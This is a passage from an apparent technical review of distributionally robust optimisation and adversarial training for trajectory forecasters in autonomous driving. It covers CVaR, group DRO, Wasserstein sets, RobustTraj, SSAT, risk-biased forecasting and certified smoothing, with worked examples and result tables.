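The 3.1 m is also the mean error over the worst 20% of the recorded scenes, and the 6.4 m is the mean over the worst 5%. The mean over the worst share $\alpha$ is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). An adversary who can multiply any scene's weight by at most $1/\alpha$ maximizes the mean error by giving the worst scenes the maximum weight until they make up the whole mix, so CVaR is the worst-case mean error over the distributions the adversary can choose. Kuhn and colleagues describe the more general result that every risk measure satisfying certain consistency axioms is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

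Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use a formula for CVaR that avoids sorting the losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\tau\Big\{\tau+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\tau,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For the worst 20%, the best threshold is $\tau$ = 2 m, which gives 2 + 5 × (0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × 10) = 3.1 m. Training can adjust $\tau$ along with the network's parameters. Scenes with a loss below $\tau$ do not affect the network.

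A KL set limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution instead of capping each weight. Abdulsamad and colleagues apply such sets to uncertain robot dynamics and show that the worst distribution reweights the original one exponentially. In the example, each type's new share is proportional to its old share times $e^{\ell/\eta}$, where a smaller $\eta$ corresponds to a larger radius. With $\eta$ = 4 m, as in the KL row, roundabouts become about 12 times as common, but straight roads still make up most of the mix.

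The last row is group DRO, the method of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It allows any mixture of groups the engineer defined in advance. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst group alone. Training therefore minimises the largest group loss.

The choice of set can change which forecaster looks best. A second forecaster with errors of 1.2, 2.1, 4 and 6 m on the four types has a mean error of 1.50 m, slightly worse than the first. But its mean error over the worst 5% of scenes is 4.4 m, compared with 6.4 m for the first, and its error on the worst group is 6 m, compared with 12 m. The first forecaster therefore does better under the ordinary training objective, and the second does better under DRO with either of these sets.

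Unlike group DRO, CVaR does not need labelled groups. In real recordings, though, the worst 1% of scenes may include tracking errors and drivers nobody could have predicted, and CVaR would emphasise those too. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar objection to general divergence sets, which they say can result in training a model for implausible distributions.

Group DRO also fails if the network memorises its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on two image tasks and a language task. With standard settings, networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, so the largest group loss was already close to zero and group DRO could barely reduce it. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, it was 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group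 DRO. Average accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO, at 93.5% compared with 95.8% for ordinary training.

These are classification tasks, and a forecaster's loss is harder to reduce to zero. But a large forecaster could still memorise a few roundabouts, and group DRO would then give them little weight. Sagawa and colleagues also propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. If C is 10 m, this adds 1 m for a group of 100 roundabouts and 0.11 m for 8,000 straight roads, so group DRO still gives weight to a small group when its training loss is low.

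### Scenes missing from the recordings

None of these sets protects against a scene that the recordings lack. If no recording shows a pickup being towed backwards, that scene's share is zero, and multiplying it by twenty leaves it at zero. A KL set around the recordings excludes any distribution that contains such a scene. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that, more generally, if scenes vary continuously, the true distribution lies outside every KL set around a finite sample, however large the radius. The problem comes from centring the set on individual recordings. Abdulsamad and colleagues instead centre theirs on a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability to unseen values.

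*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) covers two standard families besides divergence sets. Moment sets contain every distribution that satisfies conditions on quantities such as the mean and variance, so they can include new scenes. However, very different distributions can share the same moments, and Kuhn and colleagues note that moment sets always contain some implausible distributions.

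Wasserstein sets let the adversary move scenes and charge it for the distance. If $c(z,z')$ is the cost of turning scene z into scene z', the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_c(Q,\hat P)=\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

The plan M specifies how much weight moves from each recorded scene to each new one. Suppose the cost is the distance in metres that a car's track moves, and the radius is 0.05 m. The adversary can then move every track by 5 cm, one track in twenty by 1 m, or one in a hundred by 5 m, since each of these averages 0.05 m per track.

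Distant scenes are therefore possible but rare. In *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) show that, when the transport cost equals the distance and the original distribution puts all its probability on one point, a value at t times the radius from that point can have a probability of at most 1/t. They argue that this makes such sets suitable for extreme events that are hard to predict.

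### From a distribution back to single scenes

The adversary appears to have an impossible task because it has to search over all distributions near $\hat P$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce this task to a separate search for each recorded scene. If $Q_i$ describes where the weight of recorded scene $z_i$ goes, the adversary solves

$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[c(z,z_i)\big]\le\rho$$

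The shared budget $\rho$ is all that links the scenes. Now replace it with a price $\gamma\ge0$ per unit of cost, by adding $\gamma$ times the unspent budget to the objective. This cannot lower the value of any plan that stays within the budget, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the old one. With the budget gone, the adversary can treat each scene separately. It also gains nothing by splitting a scene's weight, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Choosing the price that gives the lowest bound leads to the dual form:

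$$\max_{W_c(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}$$

The steps above show only that the left side is no larger than the right. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) show in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that the two sides are equal for any continuous loss and cost. The adversary therefore alters each scene to maximise the loss minus a penalty on the change.

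Ordinary adversarial training is the special case in which a change carries no penalty up to a limit $\varepsilon$ and an infinite penalty beyond it. The dual form then reduces to the average of each scene's separate worst case within that limit, which is what attack studies report. A Wasserstein set with a gradually increasing penalty instead lets the adversary change some scenes less so that it can change others more.

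The four scene types illustrate the difference. Suppose that shifting a track by $u$ metres uses $u^2$ of the budget and raises the error by $bu$ metres, with the values of $b$ in the table. For each scene, the adversary maximises $bu-\gamma u^2$, where $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of budget used, so it chooses $u=b/(2\gamma)$. With a radius of 0.04 m², a penalty of $\gamma=4.36$ uses up the budget exactly. The table compares the resulting shifts with a fixed limit of 0.2 m for each scene, which uses the same total budget.

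| Scene type | Share | Original error | Error added per metre (b) | Shift with a fixed limit | Shift with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight roads | 80% | 1 m | 1 m | 0.20 m | 0.11 m |
| Junctions | 15% | 2 m | 2 m | 0.20 m | 0.23 m |
| Merges | 4% | 5 m | 4 m | 0.20 m | 0.46 m |
| Roundabouts | 1% | 12 m | 10 m | 0.20 m | 1.15 m |
| Mean error | | 1.42 m | | 1.69 m | 1.77 m |

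For the same budget, the worst distribution is at least as bad as the average of separate worst cases, as Sinha and colleagues also show. But an ambiguity set can have a much smaller budget than a typical attack. If an attacker could shift every track by 1 m, the mean error in this example would rise to 2.78 m.

For a neural network, the search for the worst altered scene can get stuck at a local peak. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by fixing $\gamma$, the weight of the penalty for altering a scene, instead of the radius. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the penalized loss has a single peak that gradient steps can find. Their algorithm alters each training example this way, then updates the network on the altered version. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

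The guarantee covers only small to moderate changes, since a large radius requires a low penalty on changing the data. It also excludes networks with ReLU activations, a common component whose output has a sharp corner. On handwritten digits, the method matched or outperformed other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones. A move to a new city is presumably more like a large change.

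### How far apart are two driving scenes?

The cost c determines which shifts the adversary can make, and a simple distance between tracks is a poor choice of c for driving. Moving one recorded position by 0.2 m is a tiny change by that measure, but it can imply an impossible acceleration. Following a sharper bend can move a track by many metres and still be ordinary driving. In Frenet coordinates, the tracks around a gentle bend and a sharp one may even be identical. Training a forecaster against a Wasserstein set in x-y coordinates would therefore cover different shifts from training it against one in lane coordinates, even with the same radius.

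The cost must also assign values to changes that aren't measured in metres, such as adding a pedestrian, removing a lane or turning a car into a lorry. There is no obvious way to decide how many metres adding a pedestrian should count as.

The theory allows a lot of freedom in choosing the cost. Aolaritei and colleagues show that a higher cost shrinks the set and that engineers can build side information into the cost. An infinite cost rules out a change, so an engineer could use one to exclude tracks that exceed the limits on steering and acceleration. Setting the finite costs is harder. One approach would be to compare recordings from several cities and assign low costs to the differences between them, though this would work only for shifts that resemble those differences.

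### If the past changes, does the future?

In image recognition, a slightly altered picture of an 8 is still a picture of an 8. Sinha and colleagues therefore put an infinite penalty on changing the label, so the adversary can alter only the input. In forecasting, the label is what the road user did next, and that depends on the history that the adversary alters.

This mismatch makes some error figures under attack misleading, and it also affects training. Suppose the adversary makes a car that drove at a steady 10 m/s appear to have slowed to 9 m/s. A sensible forecaster predicts 54 m of travel in six seconds, but the loss still compares that prediction with the 60 m the car actually travelled. Training on many such pairs would teach the forecaster to give less weight to slowing down. Sinha and colleagues describe this adversary as causing covariate shift, which is accurate when small changes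 to the input don't change the correct answer. Here the adversary also changes P(y | x), because it pairs a slowing car with the future of a car that kept its speed.

Letting the adversary move the future freely doesn't help either. Suppose it can change only the true endpoint, and the radius limits the average distance it moves endpoints, in metres. Moving an endpoint by a metre can raise minFDE by at most a metre, and moving it far enough from all the predicted paths raises minFDE by nearly a metre per metre moved. The worst-case error is then the ordinary average plus the radius for every forecaster, so DRO selects the same forecaster as ordinary training. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the general version of this effect, in which the radius doesn't affect the best decision because every decision is equally sensitive to the change.

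A more realistic adversary would alter the history and then generate a future that fits it. Schumann and colleagues' attack comes closer to this by constraining both the past and the future. But generating the future requires a model of how people drive, and that model may be wrong in the same unfamiliar scenes as the forecaster.

Reweighting largely avoids the problem because every recorded history keeps its recorded future, but it can still change P(y | x). If nine in ten drivers go straight after the same history and one turns, a CVaR adversary will give more weight to the turns that the forecaster missed. Groups based only on the map don't single out those turns, because all scenes with the same road layout gain or lose weight together.

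### How large should the radius be?

A common objection to DRO is that it makes models too cautious. The second forecaster in the earlier example is better at roundabouts but worse on the straight roads and junctions that make up 95% of the recordings. If the radius is very large, the solution may hardly depend on the data. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's test problem, which divides money among ten investments, the robust choice approaches an equal split as the radius grows.

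A formula can give a radius within which the true distribution lies with a chosen probability, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that this radius is too large in practice. Once there are enough samples, it shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $m$ is the number of values that describe each one. Fifty recorded positions of a single car make 100 values, so halving the radius would take $2^{100}$ times as many recordings. Real tracks vary in far fewer independent ways, which suggests that the formula's radius is much larger than a forecaster needs.

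Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn instead recommend training a model for each of several radii and keeping the radius whose model performs best on data held out from training. In their investment simulations, performance on new data improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. They ran each simulation 200 times with samples of 30, 300 and 3,000, and found this pattern every time.

Testing a forecaster on a random sample of held-out scenes shows how much protection it needs against having too few recordings, but not how much it needs against a new city. Holding out whole cities, or the unusual road layouts that Navarro and colleagues withheld, would be a better test, but a radius chosen this way might still be wrong for a different kind of shift.

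The radius can also change during a drive. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Sung, Kim and Hovakimyan, 2024) sets it according to how well a model of another road user's behaviour matches that road user's estimated actions, so the planner is more cautious when the model fits badly. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) describes several other planners that use Wasserstein sets around observed data, but notes that researchers have not adequately studied how robust neural trajectory forecasters are to distribution shift.

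## Can a forecaster be trained against an adversarial distribution shift?

In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that none of the forecasting approaches they reviewed considered robustness to adversarial distribution shifts. They proposed training a forecaster against a second network that alters its input. On lane changes faster than any in the training data, the resulting forecaster had a 30% lower cost than one trained with random noise. Related methods have cut a Transformer's error under attack by almost half or more, and researchers can now certify some pedestrian forecasters against small changes to their input. Most of this work protects against altered tracks in familiar scenes, a much narrower change than a move to a new city.

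### What the 2022 claim covered

The claim appears in the paper's discussion of related work and refers to at most eleven cited works. Six, including one survey, are about LSTMs, Transformers and similar networks. The other five, including MultiPath++ and Trajectron++, describe models that output a distribution over possible futures.

The claim would have been too broad as a statement about the whole field, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues had already attacked forecasters and tested defences. Two other 2022 papers, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues) and *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues), trained forecasters on attacked tracks. Agarwal and colleagues cite none of these three papers, although their reference list includes a survey from 2023.

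Agarwal and colleagues do not define "adversarial distribution shift", and the three papers may or may not be counterexamples depending on what it means. The methods in all three papers alter scenes one at a time within a fixed limit. The method Agarwal and colleagues propose also alters individual scenes, but it is mathematically closer to ambiguity sets.

### Two networks and one cost

In each training scene, the adversary network takes the observed tracks $s_H$ and outputs an altered version, $s_H^{adv}$. The forecaster predicts the future $\hat{s}_F$ from the altered tracks. A controller then computes the accelerations $\hat{u}$ that follow this forecast at the lowest cost. For comparison, it also computes the accelerations $u$ that it would have chosen if it had known the true future $s_F$. A single cost combines the results:

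$$J=J^C(\hat{u};s_F)-J^C(u;s_F)+\lambda_f\lVert s_F-\hat{s}_F\rVert^2-\lambda_a\lVert s_H-s_H^{adv}\rVert^2$$

The control cost $J^C$ is the vehicle's squared distance from the true target plus its squared control effort. Subtracting $J^C(u;s_F)$ leaves only the increase in control cost from acting on a wrong forecast. The weight $\lambda_f$ sets the penalty on forecast error, and $\lambda_a$ sets the penalty on large alterations. Training searches for forecaster parameters $\theta_f$ that minimise $J$ and adversary parameters $\theta_a$ that maximise it.

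Suppose a vehicle starts at position 0 and has one step in which to act. The true target is at 4, but the forecast puts it at 6. The best control for the forecast is 3, which has a true cost of (3 − 4)² + 3² = 10, while the best control for the true target is 2, which has a cost of (2 − 4)² + 2² = 8. If the adversary moved the history by 1 m and both weights are 10, the total is 10 − 8 + 10 × 4 − 10 × 1 = 32.

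Forecast error contributes 40 to this total, and the extra control cost contributes only 2. The lane-change test has a similar imbalance. With Agarwal and colleagues' settings for that test, the extra control cost can never exceed the squared forecast error, and $\lambda_f$ multiplies that error by ten. The forecaster therefore learned mostly to reduce ordinary squared error under attack, even though training included a controller.

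The forecaster starts from ordinary training on the recordings. The two networks then take turns:

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f}J(\theta_f,\theta_a),\qquad \theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_a}J(\theta_f,\theta_a)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the adversary's update uses the forecaster's new parameters. Agarwal and colleagues use Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each parameter. The controller solves a convex optimisation problem, so software can calculate how the controller's output changes with the forecast and pass that gradient back to both networks.

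The aim is a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of settings at which neither network can do better by slightly changing its own parameters. After training, Agarwal and colleagues check two conditions. Both gradients must be zero, and the curvature must have the right sign for each player:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta_f\theta_f}J\succeq 0,\qquad \nabla^2_{\theta_a\theta_a}J\preceq 0$$

They call the curvature condition sufficient, but it is only necessary. For example, $J=\theta_f^3$ has zero slope and zero curvature at $\theta_f=0$, yet a small step to the left lowers it. A sufficient test would require strict inequalities, which networks with ReLU layers, like these two, can't satisfy because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The check can therefore rule out an equilibrium but not confirm one.

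A training rule with a convergence guarantee does exist. Agarwal and colleagues decided against it because it needs second derivatives and runs slowly.

### The penalty as a price

For a fixed forecaster, let $L_i(\delta_i)$ be the cost in scene i, without the adversary's penalty, after the adversary has altered the history by $\delta_i$. The adversary then maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L_i(\delta_i)-\lambda_a\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\Big].$$

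This matches the dual form of Wasserstein DRO with the multiplier $\gamma$ fixed at $\lambda_a$. The transport cost is the squared distance between the original and altered histories, and it is infinite if the future changes. Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, along with Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, as examples of adversarial modelling but do not work out the connection.

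This training only approximates the dual form, because one network produces the alterations for all scenes, while the dual form finds the worst alteration for each scene separately. A small network may miss the worst alteration in many scenes, so the training objective can be lower than the true worst case. The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues also does not apply, because both networks have ReLU layers.

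Fixing the penalty weight also leaves the size of the shift unknown until training ends. Suppose a forecast is 1 m off, and each metre of alteration adds g metres to the error. With equal weights and no control cost, the adversary chooses the alteration δ that maximises $(1+g\delta)^2-\delta^2$. For g = 0.5, the best alteration is 0.67 m and the error grows to 1.33 m. For g = 0.9, the best alteration is 4.7 m and the error grows to 5.3 m. Once g reaches 1, the objective increases without limit as δ grows, so there is no best alteration. Small changes in the forecaster or the weights can therefore greatly change the size of the alteration. This may be one reason Agarwal and colleagues found convergence slow and sensitive to both weights.

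The adversary alters the history but leaves the recorded future unchanged, so training can also pair a history with a future that no longer fits it. Schumann and colleagues found this problem in history-only attacks.

### Lane changes above 35 m/s

The main test used 1,105 lane-change trials in which pairs of volunteers had to swap lanes within 135 m of straight road. The volunteers drove in a simulator, although Agarwal and colleagues call the data real-world in their abstract. They trained on 500 examples and tested on 100, all at speeds of up to 35 m/s (126 km/h). Their out-of-distribution examples had speeds above that limit.

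The forecaster took as input 20 time steps of both cars' positions and velocities and predicted the ego vehicle's next 20 states, which the controller tracked. Most forecasters in this literature instead predict the motion of other road users. The adversary could alter only the other car's history.

Three other forecasters used the same type of network as the game-trained one. One trained only on the original examples, another also received more examples from the same distribution, and the third received copies with random noise of unit variance. On ordinary test data, the game-trained forecaster did about as well as the one trained only on the original examples and slightly worse than the other two. On the fast lane changes, its overall cost was 30.14% lower than that of the forecaster trained with random noise, a statistically significant difference. Adding more examples from the original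 distribution made results on the fast lane changes worse than adding none.

The cost consists mainly of squared error, so a 30% reduction corresponds to roughly 12% to 20% less error in metres.

In a separate test on an artificial time series, Agarwal and colleagues trained with a noise setting of 0.01 and tested with 0.05. The game-trained forecaster's cost was 50.81% lower than that of the random-noise version.

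These tests are some evidence that training against an adversary can help with a natural shift the adversary did not imitate. The natural shift, faster driving, changed both cars' tracks, whereas the adversary altered only one. But it is unclear why the forecaster improved. The comparison included only one level of random noise, and a different level might have worked better. Adversarial training may also have taught the forecaster to rely less on the other car, which would help here but could be dangerous if that car behaved unexpectedly.

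Agarwal and colleagues also tested the forecasters on alterations produced by the final adversary, and the game-trained forecaster did much better than the others. This comparison favours the game-trained forecaster, because it had trained against that adversary. Training a new adversary against the finished forecaster would be a harder test.

Both networks had only two fully connected layers, and the forecaster used no map and predicted a single path. Agarwal and colleagues left LSTMs and Transformers to future work. Their results also cover only one kind of driving shift, on a straight road with two cars.

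### Adversarial training for larger forecasters

Cao and colleagues applied adversarial training to AgentFormer, a Transformer that draws a random vector to generate each possible future. Ordinary adversarial training worked poorly because the random draws obscured how a change to the input affects the prediction error. Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random vector with its mean while searching for an attack, which gives the search a stable gradient.

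A forecaster can also learn to ignore a history that is too unreliable. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that completes a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. When they trained it on attacked quarters, it stopped using them and drew much the same digits whatever it received. RobustTraj discourages this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(X+\delta,Y)+\mathcal{L}(X,Y)+\beta\,\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert,$$

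where X is the history, Y the future, and f the part of the network that summarises the history. The $\mathcal{L}(X,Y)$ term keeps unaltered scenes in the training, and the last term keeps the summary of an attacked history close to the original summary. RobustTraj also adds realistic trajectories generated with a vehicle model.

The table gives AgentFormer's average error in metres on nuScenes for the best of five predicted paths. Cao and colleagues trained separate versions for attacks of up to 0.5 m and up to 1 m.

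| Training | Ordinary scenes, 0.5 m version | Under 0.5 m attack | Ordinary scenes, 1 m version | Under 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| Augmentation and smoothing (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) | 2.17 | 4.14 | 2.13 | 6.62 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |

In tests on a smaller AgentFormer, the error under a 0.5 m attack was 5.44 m with plain adversarial training. Training with the more stable attack reduced it to 3.88 m, and adding all the other parts reduced it only slightly further, to 3.69 m. The other parts mainly helped on ordinary scenes, where they reduced the error from 2.61 to 2.14 m, close to the 2.05 m of a forecaster never trained on attacks.

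Cao and colleagues also connected the forecasters to a planner and attacked several frames in a row. The planner collided ten times when it used forecasts from the ordinary AgentFormer and had no collisions when it used forecasts from RobustTraj.

Because these attacks limit only how far each position moves, a 1 m attack can change the implied acceleration by 16 m/s². *AdvDO* restricted its attacks to tracks a car could drive, and these raised AgentFormer's error only to 3.39 m. Part of RobustTraj's improvement is therefore on tracks that no car could produce. The tests also used altered scenes from the dataset used for training, so they don't show whether RobustTraj would be more accurate in another city.

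### Attacks of a different kind

A forecaster trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to others. Jiao and colleagues tested this with attacks that maximise the average error, the sideways error or the lengthwise error, each moving positions by up to 1 m. Their method, SSAT, divides the network's internal representation into meaningful parts, including one for whether the car is going straight, left or right and another for the time gap to the car ahead. Training gives extra weight to mistakes where an attack makes the network predict the wrong direction.

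The table shows the error in metres under each attack. The sideways and lengthwise columns count only the error in that direction.

| Trained against | Method | Average-error attack | Sideways attack | Lengthwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error attack | Plain adversarial training | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| Average-error attack | SSAT | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Sideways attack | Plain adversarial training | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
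| Sideways attack | SSAT | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| Lengthwise attack | Plain adversarial training | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Lengthwise attack | SSAT | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

Without adversarial training, the errors were about 5.2, 1.6 and 3.7 m. SSAT did at least as well as plain training in every comparison. Plain training against the lengthwise attack gave lower errors under all three attacks than plain training against the average-error attack, and it nearly matched SSAT under the average-error attack. So an attack that maximises the error in the final test is not necessarily the best one to train against.

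SSAT made forecasts more accurate under attack but less accurate on ordinary scenes. Averaged over the training attacks, it reduced the error under the average-error attack from 5.17 to 3.51 m on the first Argoverse dataset, but raised the ordinary error from 1.43 to 1.75 m. On Argoverse 2, the ordinary error rose by 52%, from 0.79 to 1.20 m. A version that mixes attacked and ordinary scenes limited the rise to 35% but protected less against attacks. Hagenus and colleagues note that training on perturbed data often reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

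### Forecasts biased towards danger

The adversary can also alter the forecast itself. In *RAP*, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) deliberately overestimate the probability of futures with a high planning cost for the ego vehicle. Their method addresses errors in predicting people's future motion, whereas the game and the attack-based methods alter their past motion.

They start with a trained forecaster that turns a random vector Z into a future path. A second encoder then learns a new distribution q for Z by solving

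$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[C]=\mathrm{CVaR}_p(C),$$

where p is the original distribution and C is the cost of the ego vehicle's plan, which is high if the predicted path leads to a near collision. The average cost under the biased forecasts must equal the conditional value at risk (CVaR) under the original ones. Because CVaR is a worst-case average, a planner that minimises the ordinary average cost gains protection against errors in p.

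Suppose a forecast gives a pedestrian a 4% chance of walking slowly and being in the vehicle's path, which has a cost of 1, while every other outcome has a cost of 0. The average cost under this forecast is 0.04. Slow walking makes up four-fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the CVaR at that level is 0.8, and the biased forecast gives slow walking a probability of 80%. A planner that draws 16 paths from the original forecast would miss the slow-walking case 52% of the time. With the biased forecast, it would almost never miss it.

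Nishimura and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation of a pedestrian crossing ahead of a vehicle. After training, they reduced the pedestrians' average speed by 25%, which they call an adversarial distribution shift. They chose the reduction themselves and didn't search for the worst one. The table shows the average time-to-collision cost over 500 runs, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Planner | Paths sampled | Pedestrians | Cost |
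|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | As in training | 0.23 |
| Ordinary | Average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | CVaR | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 |
| RAP | Average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | CVaR | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 |
| RAP | Average cost | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 |

RAP removed about half of the increase in cost. With 64 sampled paths, its advantage over a planner that calculates CVaR itself was small, and the reported uncertainties overlap. Its advantage was clear with one path, because a single sample from an ordinary forecast gives almost no information about rare dangers.

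A biased forecast is, by design, a poor prediction of what usually happens. On Waymo recordings, the best of 16 paths had a final error of 3.82 m without bias and 10.13 m at the 95% risk level. The method needs the ego vehicle's plan to determine which futures are dangerous, but Nishimura and colleagues withheld it in the Waymo test because it would reveal the recorded future. The network had to infer the plan and sometimes biased its forecasts toward the wrong danger. The method also forecasts one road user at a time, so its forecasts are too pessimistic because they don't account for how others might act to avoid a collision.

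RAP can only increase the probability of paths that the original forecaster can generate, just as DRO that only reweights recordings cannot add events that were never recorded. Nishimura and colleagues warn that RAP may underestimate risk when a catastrophic event is extremely unlikely.

### Worst-case forecasts for a known system

Xu and He (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Probabilistic Prediction for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, derive forecasts with a worst-case guarantee. They consider a system whose next state is

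$$x_{k+1}=f_k(x_k,u_k)+w_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the control and $w_k$ is random noise. The forecaster has an approximate version of $f_k$ and estimates of the noise's mean and covariance. The ambiguity set contains every system within stated distances of these estimates. For each state and control, the forecaster outputs a distribution for the next state. Its score is the logarithm of the probability density that this distribution gives to the state that occurs, and the aim is to maximise the expected score under the worst system in the set.

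Suppose the estimated noise in a car's position along a lane has a variance of 1 m², but the true variance could be as high as 4 m². If the rest of the model is correct, the forecast with the best worst-case expected score is a normal distribution with a variance of 4 m². When the true variance is 4 m², its expected score is −2.11, compared with −2.92 for a forecast that uses the estimated variance. When the true variance is 1 m², it scores −1.74, compared with −1.42. If $f_k$ could also be wrong by 1 m, the best variance would rise to 5 m².

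The full problem is much harder, because the forecaster must choose among all possible distributions. Xu and He show that they can solve it one time step at a time, and that each step reduces to an optimisation over vectors and matrices. They still cannot find the best solution in general, so they derive two approximations. Noise-DRPP is optimal if the approximation of $f_k$ is exact. Eig-DRPP restricts the form of the forecast, and they prove an upper bound on its gap from the optimum. They also derive rules for judging whether an ambiguity set is too large or too small.

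This guarantee is stronger than any from adversarial training, but it requires an explicit model of the system and a limit on the model's error. Engineers have such models for how a car responds to steering, but not for whether a driver will yield, which is the part of the forecast most likely to change between cities.

### Certified forecasts

Adversarial training cannot prove that a stronger attack would fail, but certification can prove that any attack will fail if its alterations are no larger than a stated size. Schumann and colleagues tested randomised smoothing in 2026 and left certified guarantees to future work, although other researchers had already developed some.

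Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, apply this smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ and take either the average or the median of the forecasts. For the median $\tilde f$ of each predicted coordinate,

$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\;\le\;\tilde f(X+r)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)\quad\text{whenever }\lVert r\rVert\le R.$$

Here $q_p(X)$ is the value below which a share p of the noisy forecasts falls, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the forecasts at those percentiles are 0.8 and 1.1 m to the left, then, apart from sampling error, no alteration within R can move the median outside that range. R limits the combined movement of all the positions, so moving nine positions by 3.3 cm each already reaches the 0.1 m limit.

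More noise narrows the guaranteed range but makes the forecast less accurate, so Bahari and colleagues filter each noisy track before forecasting. They tested three pedestrian forecasters, including AutoBot. An earlier method, TrajPAC, approximates the forecaster near each scene with a linear model. Bahari and colleagues criticise it because it often needs more than 30,000 samples and its guarantee depends on the kind of noise it was fitted to.

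Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify whether a forecast stays within a safe distance of the true future. If at least a share p of the noisy copies produces a safe forecast, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For example, σ = 0.4 m and p = 97.7% give a radius of 0.8 m. The tests used 500 samples from pedestrian recordings, and a forecast counted as safe if its average error was at most 2 m. The table shows how smoothing affected the average error, in metres, for the best of 20 paths on the ETH/UCY recordings.

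| Forecaster | No smoothing | σ = 0.1 m | σ = 0.4 m | σ = 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| MID | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| MemoNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvements to a clustering step that selects 20 representative paths from the forecasts for all the noisy copies.

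They also certified every path a forecaster might produce, which is stricter than certifying the best of 20. For one pedestrian, again with a 2 m limit, Trajectron++ and MID both had a certified radius of 0.73 m, while AgentFormer and MemoNet received no certificate. With a 5 m limit, AgentFormer reached 0.70 m and MemoNet reached 0.56 m. The procedure could certify at most 0.73 m with 1,000 samples and σ = 0.3 m, so Trajectron++ and MID may be more robust than that radius suggests.

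A vehicle could not compute these certificates while driving, because they compare the forecasts with the true future, but they are useful for testing a forecaster beforehand. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies of an altered scene would still produce a safe forecast, which is weaker than guaranteeing a safe path. A limit of 2 m is also loose for pedestrians, since a shift of that size could move a pedestrian from the pavement into the road.

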